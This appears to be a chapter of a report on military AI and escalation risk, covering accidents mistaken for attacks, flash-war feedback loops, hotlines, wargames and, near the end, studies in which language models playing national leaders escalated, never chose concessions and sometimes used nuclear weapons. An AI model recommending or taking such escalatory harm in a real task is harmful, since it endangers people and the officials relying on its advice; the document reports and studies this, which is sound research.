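Military AI near a front line probably faces more hostile pressure than most civilian AI. Its attackers have a state's resources, may hold captured copies of the system, and gain a great deal from each success. The pressure may be greatest in the first weeks of a war, before the army can fix the flaws that its enemy had already found and saved for the war.

The premise that civilian systems face less hostile pressure than military ones is probably false in peacetime for weapons and targeting software. Commercial AI services and banks face far more attempted attacks, from attackers who can reach them easily and see the results. States attack them too, so being civilian offers little protection from a capable opponent. The premise is also weak for an army's office software, which faces many of the same attacks as a company's.

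A firm ranking of civilian and military systems by hostile pressure would require the number of attacks per system, the share that succeed and the time owners take to repair each flaw. Companies publish some of this for civilian systems, usually as totals across all customers. Armed forces publish almost none of it, and their enemies have good reason to hide which attacks worked. The ranking would also depend on the period measured. An average over decades of peace would probably show more pressure on civilian systems, but figures from the first month of a major war could reverse that.

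## Accidents read as attacks

The armed-drone example assumed a 1% chance that a failure would set off escalation. The closest thing to evidence about that chance is the record of accidents that governments mistook, or could have mistaken, for attacks. *AI International Security* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists miscalculation and escalation among the main dangers that AI poses to global security.

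### Judging an unexplained event

When a missile crosses a border without warning, the government on the other side has to estimate how likely it is to be an attack, then decide whether it can afford to wait for better evidence. As with a missile warning, its estimate depends on prior suspicion and on how well the details fit an attack. In terms of odds,

odds of an attack = odds before knowing the details × fit

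where fit is how many times more likely the details are in an attack than in an accident. Suppose that in quiet times the government considers an accident four times as likely as an attack, and that in a crisis it believes the reverse. The numbers in the table are invented.

| What the missile did | Fit | Chance of an attack, quiet times | Chance of an attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed in farmland without a warhead | 1/20 | 1% | 17% |
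| Exploded in farmland | 1/2 | 11% | 67% |
| Exploded on an airbase | 10 | 71% | 98% |

Let P be the chance of an attack, W the harm from waiting if it is one, and R the harm from retaliating against an accident. Immediate retaliation then makes sense on average only if

P × W > (1 − P) × R

At a 17% chance of attack, retaliation is justified only if waiting would be five times as harmful as retaliating by mistake. A government might believe that if it expected to lose its air force within ten minutes, but not if the only damage was a hole in a field.

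The formula leaves out motive. A government that already wants a war may accept weak evidence of an attack, and a government that wants to avoid one may accept a doubtful excuse.

### Nine incidents

| Event | True cause | First reading | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Maine explodes in Havana harbour, 1898 | Uncertain; probably a fire inside the ship | A Spanish mine | War between the United States and Spain ten weeks later |
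| American U-2 spy plane strays into Soviet airspace, 27 October 1962 | Navigation error near the North Pole | Possibly a nuclear bomber | Soviet fighters tried to intercept it but did not fire |
| Explosions around the Soviet submarine B-59, 27 October 1962 | Small charges that US ships dropped to make it surface | Possibly the start of a war | The captain reportedly ordered a nuclear torpedo made ready, then surfaced |
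| Second attack reported in the Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | False radar and sonar contacts; no attack took place | North Vietnamese boats attacking two US destroyers | US air strikes, and a vote in Congress authorising wider war |
| Korean Air Lines 007 strays into Soviet airspace, 1983 | Crew probably left the autopilot in the wrong mode | An American spy plane | A Soviet fighter shot it down, killing 269 people; no military retaliation |
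| USS Vincennes shoots down Iran Air 655, 1988 | Crew mistook an airliner for a fighter | Iran called it deliberate | No open retaliation; ceasefire with Iraq seven weeks later |
| US aircraft bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | By the US account, the CIA had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency | China called it deliberate | Protests and suspended military talks; the United States paid compensation |
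| Indian BrahMos missile lands in Pakistan, 2022 | Indian officers broke procedure | An unidentified high-speed object from India | Protest and a demand for a joint inquiry |
| Missile kills two people in Przewodów, Poland, 2022 | Probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that went astray | A Russian missile | Poland raised the readiness of some units and consulted its allies |

Of the nine incidents, only the Maine and the Gulf of Tonkin preceded a war or a major expansion of one. That proportion can't be applied to military accidents in general, because these incidents are famous and most accidents are not. In both cases, the United States was already fighting or close to it, and had time to check what had happened. Hours before the air strikes of August 1964, the American commander at sea reported that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the contacts, and suggested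 a full evaluation before any further action. President Lyndon Johnson ordered the strikes that day.

Both sides misread the Korean Air Lines 007 incident. Soviet commanders took the lost airliner for a spy plane and shot it down, and President Ronald Reagan's administration accused them of knowingly killing civilians. American intelligence analysts later concluded that the Soviet air-defence staff had probably not known what they were shooting at.

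### The explosion of the Maine

The battleship Maine exploded in Havana harbour on the evening of 15 February 1898, killing about 260 of her crew. Spain ruled Cuba and had been fighting a rebellion there for three years. American newspapers had printed lurid accounts of Spanish cruelty, so suspicion was high before the explosion. The ship was also at a mooring that the Spanish authorities had assigned, which seemed to fit an attack.

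Spain offered a joint investigation, but the United States refused and held its own. In March a US naval court concluded that a mine under the ship had set off her ammunition, though it could not say who had laid the mine. Spanish investigators concluded that the explosion had started inside the ship, noting that witnesses had seen no column of water and no dead fish. President William McKinley asked Congress in April for authority to intervene in Cuba, and Congress declared war on 25 April.

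In 1976 Admiral Hyman Rickover published a study that attributed the explosion to heat from a fire in a coal bunker next to the ammunition. A computer analysis for National Geographic in 1998 found this possible but could not rule out a mine. The naval court therefore probably reached the wrong answer, despite weeks of work and access to the wreck. Extra time helps only if investigators are willing to accept that an apparent attack may have been an accident.

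The explosion was only one cause of the war, but it made opposing the war much harder for American politicians. In his message to Congress, McKinley also cited the suffering of Cubans and the damage to American trade. He argued that the loss of the Maine, whoever had caused it, showed that Spain could not keep a visiting ship safe.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, near the end of the Iran-Iraq War, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter diving towards them, but the ship's Aegis air-defence system recorded the airliner climbing, and the airliner was broadcasting a civilian code. Seven minutes after take-off, the captain ordered two missiles fired, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigators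 found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew had misread its data under stress.

Iran called the shootdown a deliberate crime. If the investigators were right, Iran was wrong, but its inference was reasonable. A warship with one of the world's most advanced radars had hit a scheduled flight in daylight, and the US Navy had sunk or damaged several Iranian vessels in April. The Navy later gave the captain a medal for his service in command, which made it harder for Iranians to believe that the shootdown was a terrible mistake.

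Two weeks after the shootdown, Iran accepted a UN ceasefire that it had resisted for a year, and the fighting with Iraq stopped on 20 August. Iran's army had been losing battles since April, so its leaders had strong reasons to stop anyway. Some historians think they also took the shootdown as a sign that the United States was about to enter the war on Iraq's side. If so, a false belief that the attack was deliberate helped to end the war, because a government that thinks it has been attacked may still decide it is too weak to fight.

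The bombing of Pan Am flight 103 may have been an exception to the lack of retaliation. The bomb destroyed the plane over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988, killing 270 people. In some early reports, American intelligence analysts suspected that Iran had paid for the bombing in revenge. Prosecutors instead charged two Libyan agents, and a Scottish court convicted one of them.

### The BrahMos launch

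India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons. On 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan at about three times the speed of sound and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, 124 kilometres from the border. It carried no live warhead and hurt nobody, but it damaged some property, and airliners were flying in the area.

Pakistan's military described the object publicly the next day and asked India to explain. India said nothing publicly until 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan called this explanation simplistic and demanded a joint inquiry, which India refused. In August the Indian air force dismissed three officers for breaking procedure. It later told a court that a crew had left the missiles connected to a junction box from which they could be launched. India's first account was therefore incomplete at best, although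 the launch was an accident, as India had said.

Pakistan had good reasons to wait. A single missile without a warhead made a poor attack, nothing followed it, and the two armies had renewed a ceasefire in Kashmir a year earlier. Pakistan also had little to lose by waiting. Even so, Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India and held back because an initial assessment suggested something was amiss.

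The same launch would have been far more dangerous in May 2025, when India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days. Pakistan would have been expecting Indian missiles, and one launched by accident with a live warhead would have looked like the others.

### What AI could change

A government must explain an accident to people who have little reason to believe the explanation. *Autonomous and Automated Weapon Systems and Traditional Dynamics Conflict Escalation*, published on the Australian defence website The Forge, warns that errors in automated and autonomous systems can cause escalation when others mistake these errors for deliberate acts.

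When a weapon chooses its own target, investigators have nobody to question about that choice. After the BrahMos launch, India could identify officers, dismiss them and describe what they had done wrong. If an AI system had ordered the launch, investigators could have questioned the people who tested and deployed it, but they might not have known why it acted when it did. Fujimoto and Benz say the methods researchers use to study what happens inside neural networks cannot yet provide conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

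Evidence about software is also hard to share. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, describes how a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in 1991. Army investigators traced the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. To do this, they needed to know how the software worked and how operators had used it. Giving a rival the same information about a current weapon would show the rival how to defeat it. The rival might also doubt that the records were genuine, since log files are easier to forge than wreckage.

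A weapon that has lost contact with its commanders could break a ceasefire. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys uses the Battle of New Orleans as the name for a problem of scattered command. British and American troops fought that battle in January 1815, two weeks after negotiators in Europe had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. A drone without a radio link could strike an hour after a ceasefire began, and the other side might think the ceasefire had been broken on purpose.

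Governments could also blame software for attacks they had ordered. If a government would blame software equally readily after an attack and after an accident, its statement should not change anyone's estimate of which one happened. The excuse has little value in court. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, argues that a state is always responsible under international humanitarian law when its own weapons malfunction. But because a state can be responsible for an accident too, a ruling against it may not help the victim's government judge whether to expect another attack.

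China used a similar excuse in February 2023, saying that force majeure, an event outside its control, had carried a civilian balloon over the United States. The US government called it a spy balloon and shot it down. An explanation is more convincing if it comes with an action that a deliberate attacker would be reluctant to take. The responsible government could ground every weapon of the same type, pay compensation at once or let foreign inspectors visit the launch site.

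AI might also make real accidents easier to believe. If every army knows that autonomous drones go astray, a single stray drone is weaker evidence of hostile intent. Baltic governments did not treat the Ukrainian drones that came down on their territory in 2026 as Ukrainian attacks, though their friendly relations with Ukraine helped. Rivals would be less ready to believe in an accident, and a government planning an attack could start with one drone and pass it off as a stray.

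### Experiments on blame and intent

People tend to see harm as intended. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which the philosopher Joshua Knobe told participants about a chief executive who starts a profitable programme and says he does not care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. *Inferring Intentions from Consequences* (Chu, Holmes and Traven, 2021) reports two survey experiments on war, in which people were more likely to see an action as intentional if its consequences were morally bad.

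This bias could turn an accident into a cycle of retaliation. Citizens of the harmed country may demand punishment for what they believe was a deliberate attack. The other government, knowing that the harm was accidental, may then see the punishment as unprovoked aggression.

Autonomy seems to reduce the blame people place on individual soldiers. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. Participants blamed a drone's operator less for a mistake that killed civilians when the drone had more autonomy. The study does not show that they blamed the government less, and a foreign public might react quite differently from the public of the country that fired.

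Other surveys measure whether people would accept such weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with 999 Americans, found that their attitudes depended significantly on how accident-prone they believed the weapons to be. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. People in rival countries therefore seem to share a dislike of unreliable weapons, but these findings do not show how they would judge a rival's accident.

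Wargames come closer to the decisions that officials would face. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the military, government, intelligence and academia, and divided them into 48 teams that advised a fictional US president. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats were harassing an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near Taiwan, and the teams had to recommend whether to let a new AI system control the ships' defensive weapons. The researchers told some teams that the system assessed threats correctly 95–99% of the time and told others 70–85%. They also varied the crew's training.

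The president switched the system on regardless of what the teams recommended. After three days, an American destroyer in the system's network fired on the militia boats and killed many of the people aboard. In half the teams' scenarios, China then called for calm and withdrew its boats, while in the others it claimed control of the sea and air around Taiwan.

China's behaviour affected what the teams recommended, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. With only about 24 teams in each condition, the experiment could have missed modest effects. Teams that had recommended aggressive action before the accident did so again afterwards 94% of the time, compared with 65% for teams that had started cautiously. The researchers counted even intelligence gathering as aggressive, so these figures do not measure willingness to start a war.

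The players in this game were on the side that had misfired, so they already knew it was an accident. A better test of misreading would have them play the Chinese side and vary what the US told them, how soon it told them and whether it offered proof.

A machine's loss can also be easier to forgive than a person's. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames with national security professionals in which an opponent shot down either a drone or an aircraft with a crew. The World's *Ladder Theory Part I* (2022) quotes him explaining that players showed restraint after losing drones because they saw little need to weaken the rival's ability to attack again and because the loss of a machine did not provoke strong emotions.

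This finding fits a real case from June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that it might have killed 150 people and would have been disproportionate. But such restraint applies when the loss is a machine, so it offers little reassurance about how a country would respond if an autonomous weapon killed a crew.

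### Do accidents cause wars?

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that no wars are accidental, although leaders often do not intend them to be so long or bloody. In *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, Pottinger and Turpin (2024) apply his argument to Taiwan. They warn that worrying too much about accidents can be dangerous, because if the United States holds back for fear of provoking China, Xi Jinping could become more optimistic about a war.

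The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion about the First World War, the usual example of a war that nobody wanted. He argued that Europe's leaders understood the risks they were taking and had not lost control of events. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter reported finding only three wars since 1816 that a state had started because it feared an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967. This is strong evidence that such fear rarely starts a war by itself, but weaker evidence about accidents that make an existing quarrel worse.

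Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), drew the opposite lesson from the safety record of American nuclear forces. He found many dangerous incidents and argued that the organisations responsible had been slow to learn from them. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the British think tank Chatham House, examined 13 cases between 1962 and 2002, including the B-59 and several false warnings of missile attack. It concluded that individual judgement, sometimes in defiance of procedure, had often prevented disaster, and that this was partly a matter of luck. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains that the disagreement matters for AI because adding complex software is inherently risky if luck prevented nuclear war, whereas better training could keep the risk manageable if skill and planning did.

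Both sides choose their evidence in ways that favour their conclusions. Every war requires someone to order troops to fight, so a historian who counts any such order as proof of a deliberate war will never find an accidental one, even if a broken radar led directly to the fighting. Lists of near-misses make accidents look more dangerous than they usually are, because they leave out the thousands of collisions, stray aircraft and misfires that nobody mistook for an attack. But no accident has led to nuclear war, so the lists cannot show how close the near-misses came to causing one.

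Kapitonenko notes that people often describe wars as accidents or mistakes, yet many theories of international relations assume that leaders choose rationally. Leaders can choose a war partly because of an accident, so asking how much the accident raised the chance of war is more useful than asking whether the war was "accidental".

Suppose the United States and Spain had a 60% chance of going to war in 1898 without the explosion of the USS Maine and a 90% chance after it. The explosion would then have added 30 percentage points, even though McKinley and Congress decided to go to war. In a calm period, a stray missile might raise the chance of war from 0.1% to 0.3%, adding only 0.2 points.

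Those added points are q in the formula for expected harm. In a calm year, with q at 0.2%, the armed drone from the earlier comparison would cause 40 expected deaths per failure, fewer than the hospital software's 72. In a crisis, with q at 30%, the same drone would cause about 3,000.

### Hotlines and incident agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, because messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. Such lines help only if governments use them. India and Pakistan had a military hotline in March 2022, but India reportedly did not use it to warn Pakistan about the BrahMos. Their 2005 agreement to announce missile tests in advance covered only ballistic missiles. After American forces shot down the Chinese balloon in 2023, the US defence secretary requested a call with his Chinese counterpart, who refused.

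The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to prevent dangerous encounters before anyone needed a hotline. For years, American and Soviet ships had manoeuvred close to each other, and their aircraft had flown low over the other side's ships. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other, banned simulated attacks such as aiming guns at a passing vessel, and introduced standard signals. Officers from the two navies also met every year to discuss complaints.

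Horowitz judges that the agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. It also could not stop deliberate acts. In February 1988, two Soviet ships rammed two American warships in the Black Sea to challenge the Americans' right to sail there, though neither side opened fire.

Horowitz proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems, which could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. Governments would share information about the systems they deploy and send each other notifications that could stop an accident from escalating. Fujimoto and Benz explain that such confidence-building measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of by limiting weapons. Governments might therefore be able to agree on these measures before they can agree on limits for military AI.

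Such an agreement is harder to apply to software than to ships, because a captain can see another ship turn towards him but can't see how much autonomy a drone has. Horowitz also notes that a software failure is difficult to show to be an accident, and that sharing information could reveal a weapon's abilities or help a rival improve its own. He expects an agreement to work best in peacetime. Rules about visible behaviour might be the easiest to enforce. For example, both sides could use radar to check that autonomous boats kept a minimum distance from foreign warships.

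In September 2026, CNN revealed that false AI-assisted intelligence had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. A week later, on 25 September, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. It also announced regular talks, with the next exchange due by November.

Talks between officials every few months could help the two governments agree on what counts as an incident. An accident like the one in the Taiwan wargame would need a faster channel, such as a hotline that reaches officers at any hour who know where the weapon is and can order it to stop. Using the hotline for minor faults in quiet times would also help, because officers who have truthfully reported harmless malfunctions are easier to believe when they report one that has killed people.

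## Escalation between automated forces

A hotline helps only if people have time to use it. If both sides' forces respond to each other automatically, a small clash could become a battle before anyone picks up the phone. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre called this a "flash war", after the flash crashes in which trading programs have made stock prices plunge within minutes. Even if each system followed its rules exactly, together they could produce a battle that neither government wanted.

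### The response ratio

Suppose an armed boat fires one shot by mistake, and both sides' automated boats fire back an average of 1.5 shots for every shot they receive. If k is this response ratio, the nth response averages k^n shots. If the boats respond once per second and a person needs 30 seconds to act, 30 responses come first. The table includes two other ratios, and its fractions are averages over many such clashes.

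| Response ratio | Shots in the 10th response | Shots in the 30th response | All shots after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58 | 192,000 | 575,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 17 | 182 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 5 |

With a ratio of 0.8, the total never exceeds five shots, because 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. Intervening quickly therefore makes little difference. With a ratio of 1.5, a person who stepped in after ten seconds instead of 30 would prevent almost all the firing.

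Designers can set the ratio of shots fired to shots detected in software, but they cannot control how the enemy's actions will look to their sensors. Suppose both sides' systems fire 0.9 shots for each shot they detect, so that each response would be smaller than the last if their sensors were accurate. If the sensors on both sides overestimate incoming fire by 25%, the real ratio is 0.9 × 1.25, or about 1.13, and the 30th response is 34 times the size of the first shot.

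### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

The usual evidence for flash wars comes from finance. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded. Staff of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, gave the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

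*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that account at length. At 2:32 p.m. an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

That rule created a feedback loop. If traders exchanged 30,000 contracts in a minute, the program would try to sell 2,700 in the next. If they then doubled the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, it would try to sell 5,400, although no new buyers had appeared. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did trade this way. In about 15 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

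By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then halted E-mini trading for five seconds, as they do automatically when a chain of waiting orders threatens to push the price outside a set range. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange set a new starting price by auction, and prices began to recover. The regulators concluded that a pause gives people time to reassess and programs time to reset (reproduced on the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010).

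The timing supports them, since CME Group, which owns the exchange, reports that the price had already reached its low when the pause began. Low prices might have attracted buyers even without a pause, but individual shares offer a rough comparison, because they had no uniform pause across exchanges and some kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. In June the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

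Pauses can also do harm. According to Fi-Desk's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*, the Bank of England thought that trading halts at the same exchange might have amplified a sudden fall in the pound in October 2016.

Writers who warn of flash wars sometimes exaggerate the role of high-speed trading programs in the 2010 flash crash. *Preventing a flash war*, by Brown, Gould and Hamilton of the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, calls them the primary drivers of the crash. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*, the official report found that high-frequency trading did not cause the crash but may have made it worse. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active traders behaved the same way during the fall as on the three days before. Their finding is a more useful warning for armed forces, because a program that becomes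 dangerous when conditions change might pass tests under normal conditions.

Automated trading systems face opponents too. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to placing large orders he meant to cancel, and American prosecutors said this had contributed to the 2010 flash crash.

But markets and battles differ in ways that weaken the analogy. The 2010 crash grew worse because buyers withdrew, whereas forces that withdraw from a battle usually make it smaller. Falling prices also attract bargain hunters, who can slow the fall, while the only comparable restraint in a battle is fear of what comes next. Finally, a missile strike cannot be undone, but exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices.

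### A pause between enemies

An exchange can pause trading because every order passes through its computers. Enemies share no such system, so Brown and his co-authors propose a treaty requiring each side to build a pause into its AI. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation, based perhaps on the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the types of weapons in use. If the measure rose too fast, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems would suspend or reduce attacks. Surveillance would continue so commanders could see what was happening.

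The two sides would have different sensors and might calculate different values for the same battle. Either could also secretly keep a version of its software without the pause, and inspectors would struggle to find it. Brown and his co-authors acknowledge that an aggressor might advance slowly enough to avoid triggering the pause, or trigger it on purpose just after seizing what it wanted. They accept that a defender could lose ground this way and think that is better than a wider war, though a small country whose capital is an hour from the border might disagree.

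A government can also end the loop without a treaty by limiting its own responses. If one side's responses are 1.5 times the size of the attacks they answer and the other's are 0.6 times, each full round is 0.9 times the size of the last (1.5 × 0.6) and the exchange dies out. For example, a government could let its systems shoot down incoming missiles automatically but require an officer's order to attack the launchers. Destroying a missile in flight gives the enemy's system little new to respond to. A rival who knew about this rule would still face retaliation, but it would come later.

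The length of the pause also matters. An official committee that reviewed the 2010 crash thought a five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Officers would need at least several minutes to find out why a boat had opened fire.

### Slow weapons, limited ammunition and human approval

Most weapons are too slow for one response per second. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second takes nearly seven minutes to cover 100 kilometres. If each side waited for the other's missile to land before firing again, 30 responses would take more than three hours. A system that responded to the launch itself could fire many missiles before the first one arrived. The times in the table are rough and invented, and the response ratio stays at 1.5.

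| What each side waits for before responding | Time per response | Responses in 30 seconds | Size of the latest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of gunfire or jamming at close range | 1 second | 30 | 192,000 times the first shot |
| Detection of a missile launch | 10 seconds | 3 | 3.4 times |
| An officer's approval | 2 minutes | None | None |
| Impact of a missile fired from 100 kilometres away | Nearly 7 minutes | None | None |

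Flash wars are therefore most plausible where opposing forces are very close together, or where they fight with radio signals and computer code.

Ammunition also runs out long before the 30th response. If each side had 100 missiles and the two sides could somehow exchange one response per second, the side that fired first would use its last missile after 10 seconds and the other side after 11. They could fire only 200 missiles in total, but a person who could act only after 30 seconds would be too late to prevent any of the launches.

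Requiring human approval is a better safeguard. Few systems are allowed to fire without it, and most of those are air defences, which shoot at incoming objects rather than at the enemy's launchers. Two such batteries facing each other would not start an escalation loop unless one mistakenly shot down the other side's aircraft.

However, an officer who approves every recommendation delays the escalation but doesn't reduce it. At two minutes per approval, the tenth response comes after 20 minutes and is still 58 times the size of the first shot. The delay helps only if someone uses it to stop the exchange. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also warns that governments may authorise local commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, or adopt launch on warning, if they fear losing a fast conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision.

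### Wargames with human players

No battle is confirmed to have escalated in this way, so researchers have studied simulated crises. They can use wargames to find sequences of events that planners had overlooked, and controlled experiments to test whether one condition changes the players' decisions. Neither method can show how often real commanders would do the same, because the designers choose the crisis and the players know that nobody will die.

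*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame involving AI and autonomous systems, run by RAND, an American research institute. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. This is worrying because handing control to a machine to show resolve also removes the person who could interrupt the escalation.

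RAND calls the report exploratory. One wargame can show that machine speed can cause unintended escalation, but researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, with fast and slow systems, to estimate how much speed adds to the risk.

Players in Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames showed restraint after losing drones, which suggests that two drone fleets would have a low response ratio as long as people chose the responses. An automated system would show the same restraint only if its designers had written it into the rules. Players might also show less restraint if they lost hundreds of drones in a minute.

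RAND's game suggested that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than drones do. Using drones could therefore lead to more frequent but milder clashes, and could either raise or lower the overall chance of war.

### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have let AI models play the leaders. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4, in a simulation with eight invented countries. In each game, copies of a single model ran all eight. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and that some began arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Newer models have long since replaced those tested, so the 2024 study is now mainly of historical interest.

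In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met in six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but no numbers ranking their severity. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

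The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic strikes would hit the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
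| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so the last column represents one war for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose its war, but Payne's main text attributes both of GPT-5.2's to the accident rule, which escalated severe attacks or threats to all-out war. Some of his footnotes, however, describe them as GPT-5.2's choice. Both accidents came on the last turn of a game, so the games do not show how an opponent would have interpreted them.

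Threats provoked further escalation more often than they made the other side yield. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Deadlines seemed to have a large effect on GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate their effect from the effect of the scenarios' other features.

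Some of this aggression may come from the game. It always produced a winner, and the instructions described the leader of one of the two countries as tolerant of risk. The Vals AI targeting tests showed that models can behave very differently when they think a task is a game. Payne himself argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers compare them with known patterns of human reasoning.

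Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Payne's games. Jensen and colleagues ran the closest study, but they asked single questions with no opponent to respond. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model advised. Each model answered every version five times, with the options in a different order each time. On the escalation questions, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. ERNIE had the lowest share and GLM the highest, and both are Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it chose no escalation in 58%.

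These rates look far lower than Payne's, partly because he counted whole games rather than turns. A model with a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 26% of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns. The gap between the two studies is still large after this adjustment. An opponent that keeps escalating, the different models and the pressure to win might each explain some of it.

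The answers in Jensen and colleagues' test also depended on which country the model advised and what the scenario said. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three did so more often after the researchers added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Differences between countries are not necessarily errors, since a weaker state may have fewer conventional options. Another study the researchers cite found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

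Neither of the 2026 studies reproduces real command, in which a leader can ask for more intelligence, consult allies or listen to officers who object. Language models are more likely to draft options for leaders than to make the decision, so the most relevant result is how often a model changes its answer. In Jensen and colleagues' test, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. An officer who asked once would not know that the same question might produce a different recommendation a minute later. Asking several times would reveal this inconsistency, though five matching answers could still all be wrong.

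## Errors discovered late

An army that bombs the wrong building may never find out, whereas researchers who run a simulated crisis can look up every mistake afterwards. Late discovery does the most damage when the same fault causes more strikes, because it lengthens the intervention time, T, in the formula for expected harm. It also leads commanders to underestimate how often a system fails, so they may use a faulty system for more tasks.

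### How armed forces assess a strike

In American doctrine, the usual check on an attack's results is battle damage assessment. Analysts first judge the physical damage, mostly from satellite images or video from the attacking aircraft. They then estimate whether the target can still function, and finally how its loss affects the enemy's wider forces, for example whether destroying one radar has left a gap in the enemy's coverage. If the damage is too slight, they can recommend another attack.

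All of this assumes that the target was what the planners thought it was. If a missile flattens a flour mill listed as an ammunition store, the analysts will record a success. In September 2015, aircraft of the American-led coalition against Islamic State bombed two family homes in Mosul, Iraq, and killed four people. The coalition then published a video of the strike, describing it as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. The video showed the damage accurately, but analysts can rarely tell from rubble what a building was used for.

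Someone on the ground could discover a mistaken strike by asking the neighbours, but most targets lie in territory that the attacker does not control. Inquiries into civilian deaths are separate from damage assessment and usually begin only after somebody reports a death. In 2021 the New York Times reviewed 1,311 of the Pentagon's assessments of such reports from the air war against Islamic State. Investigators had visited the site in one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two.

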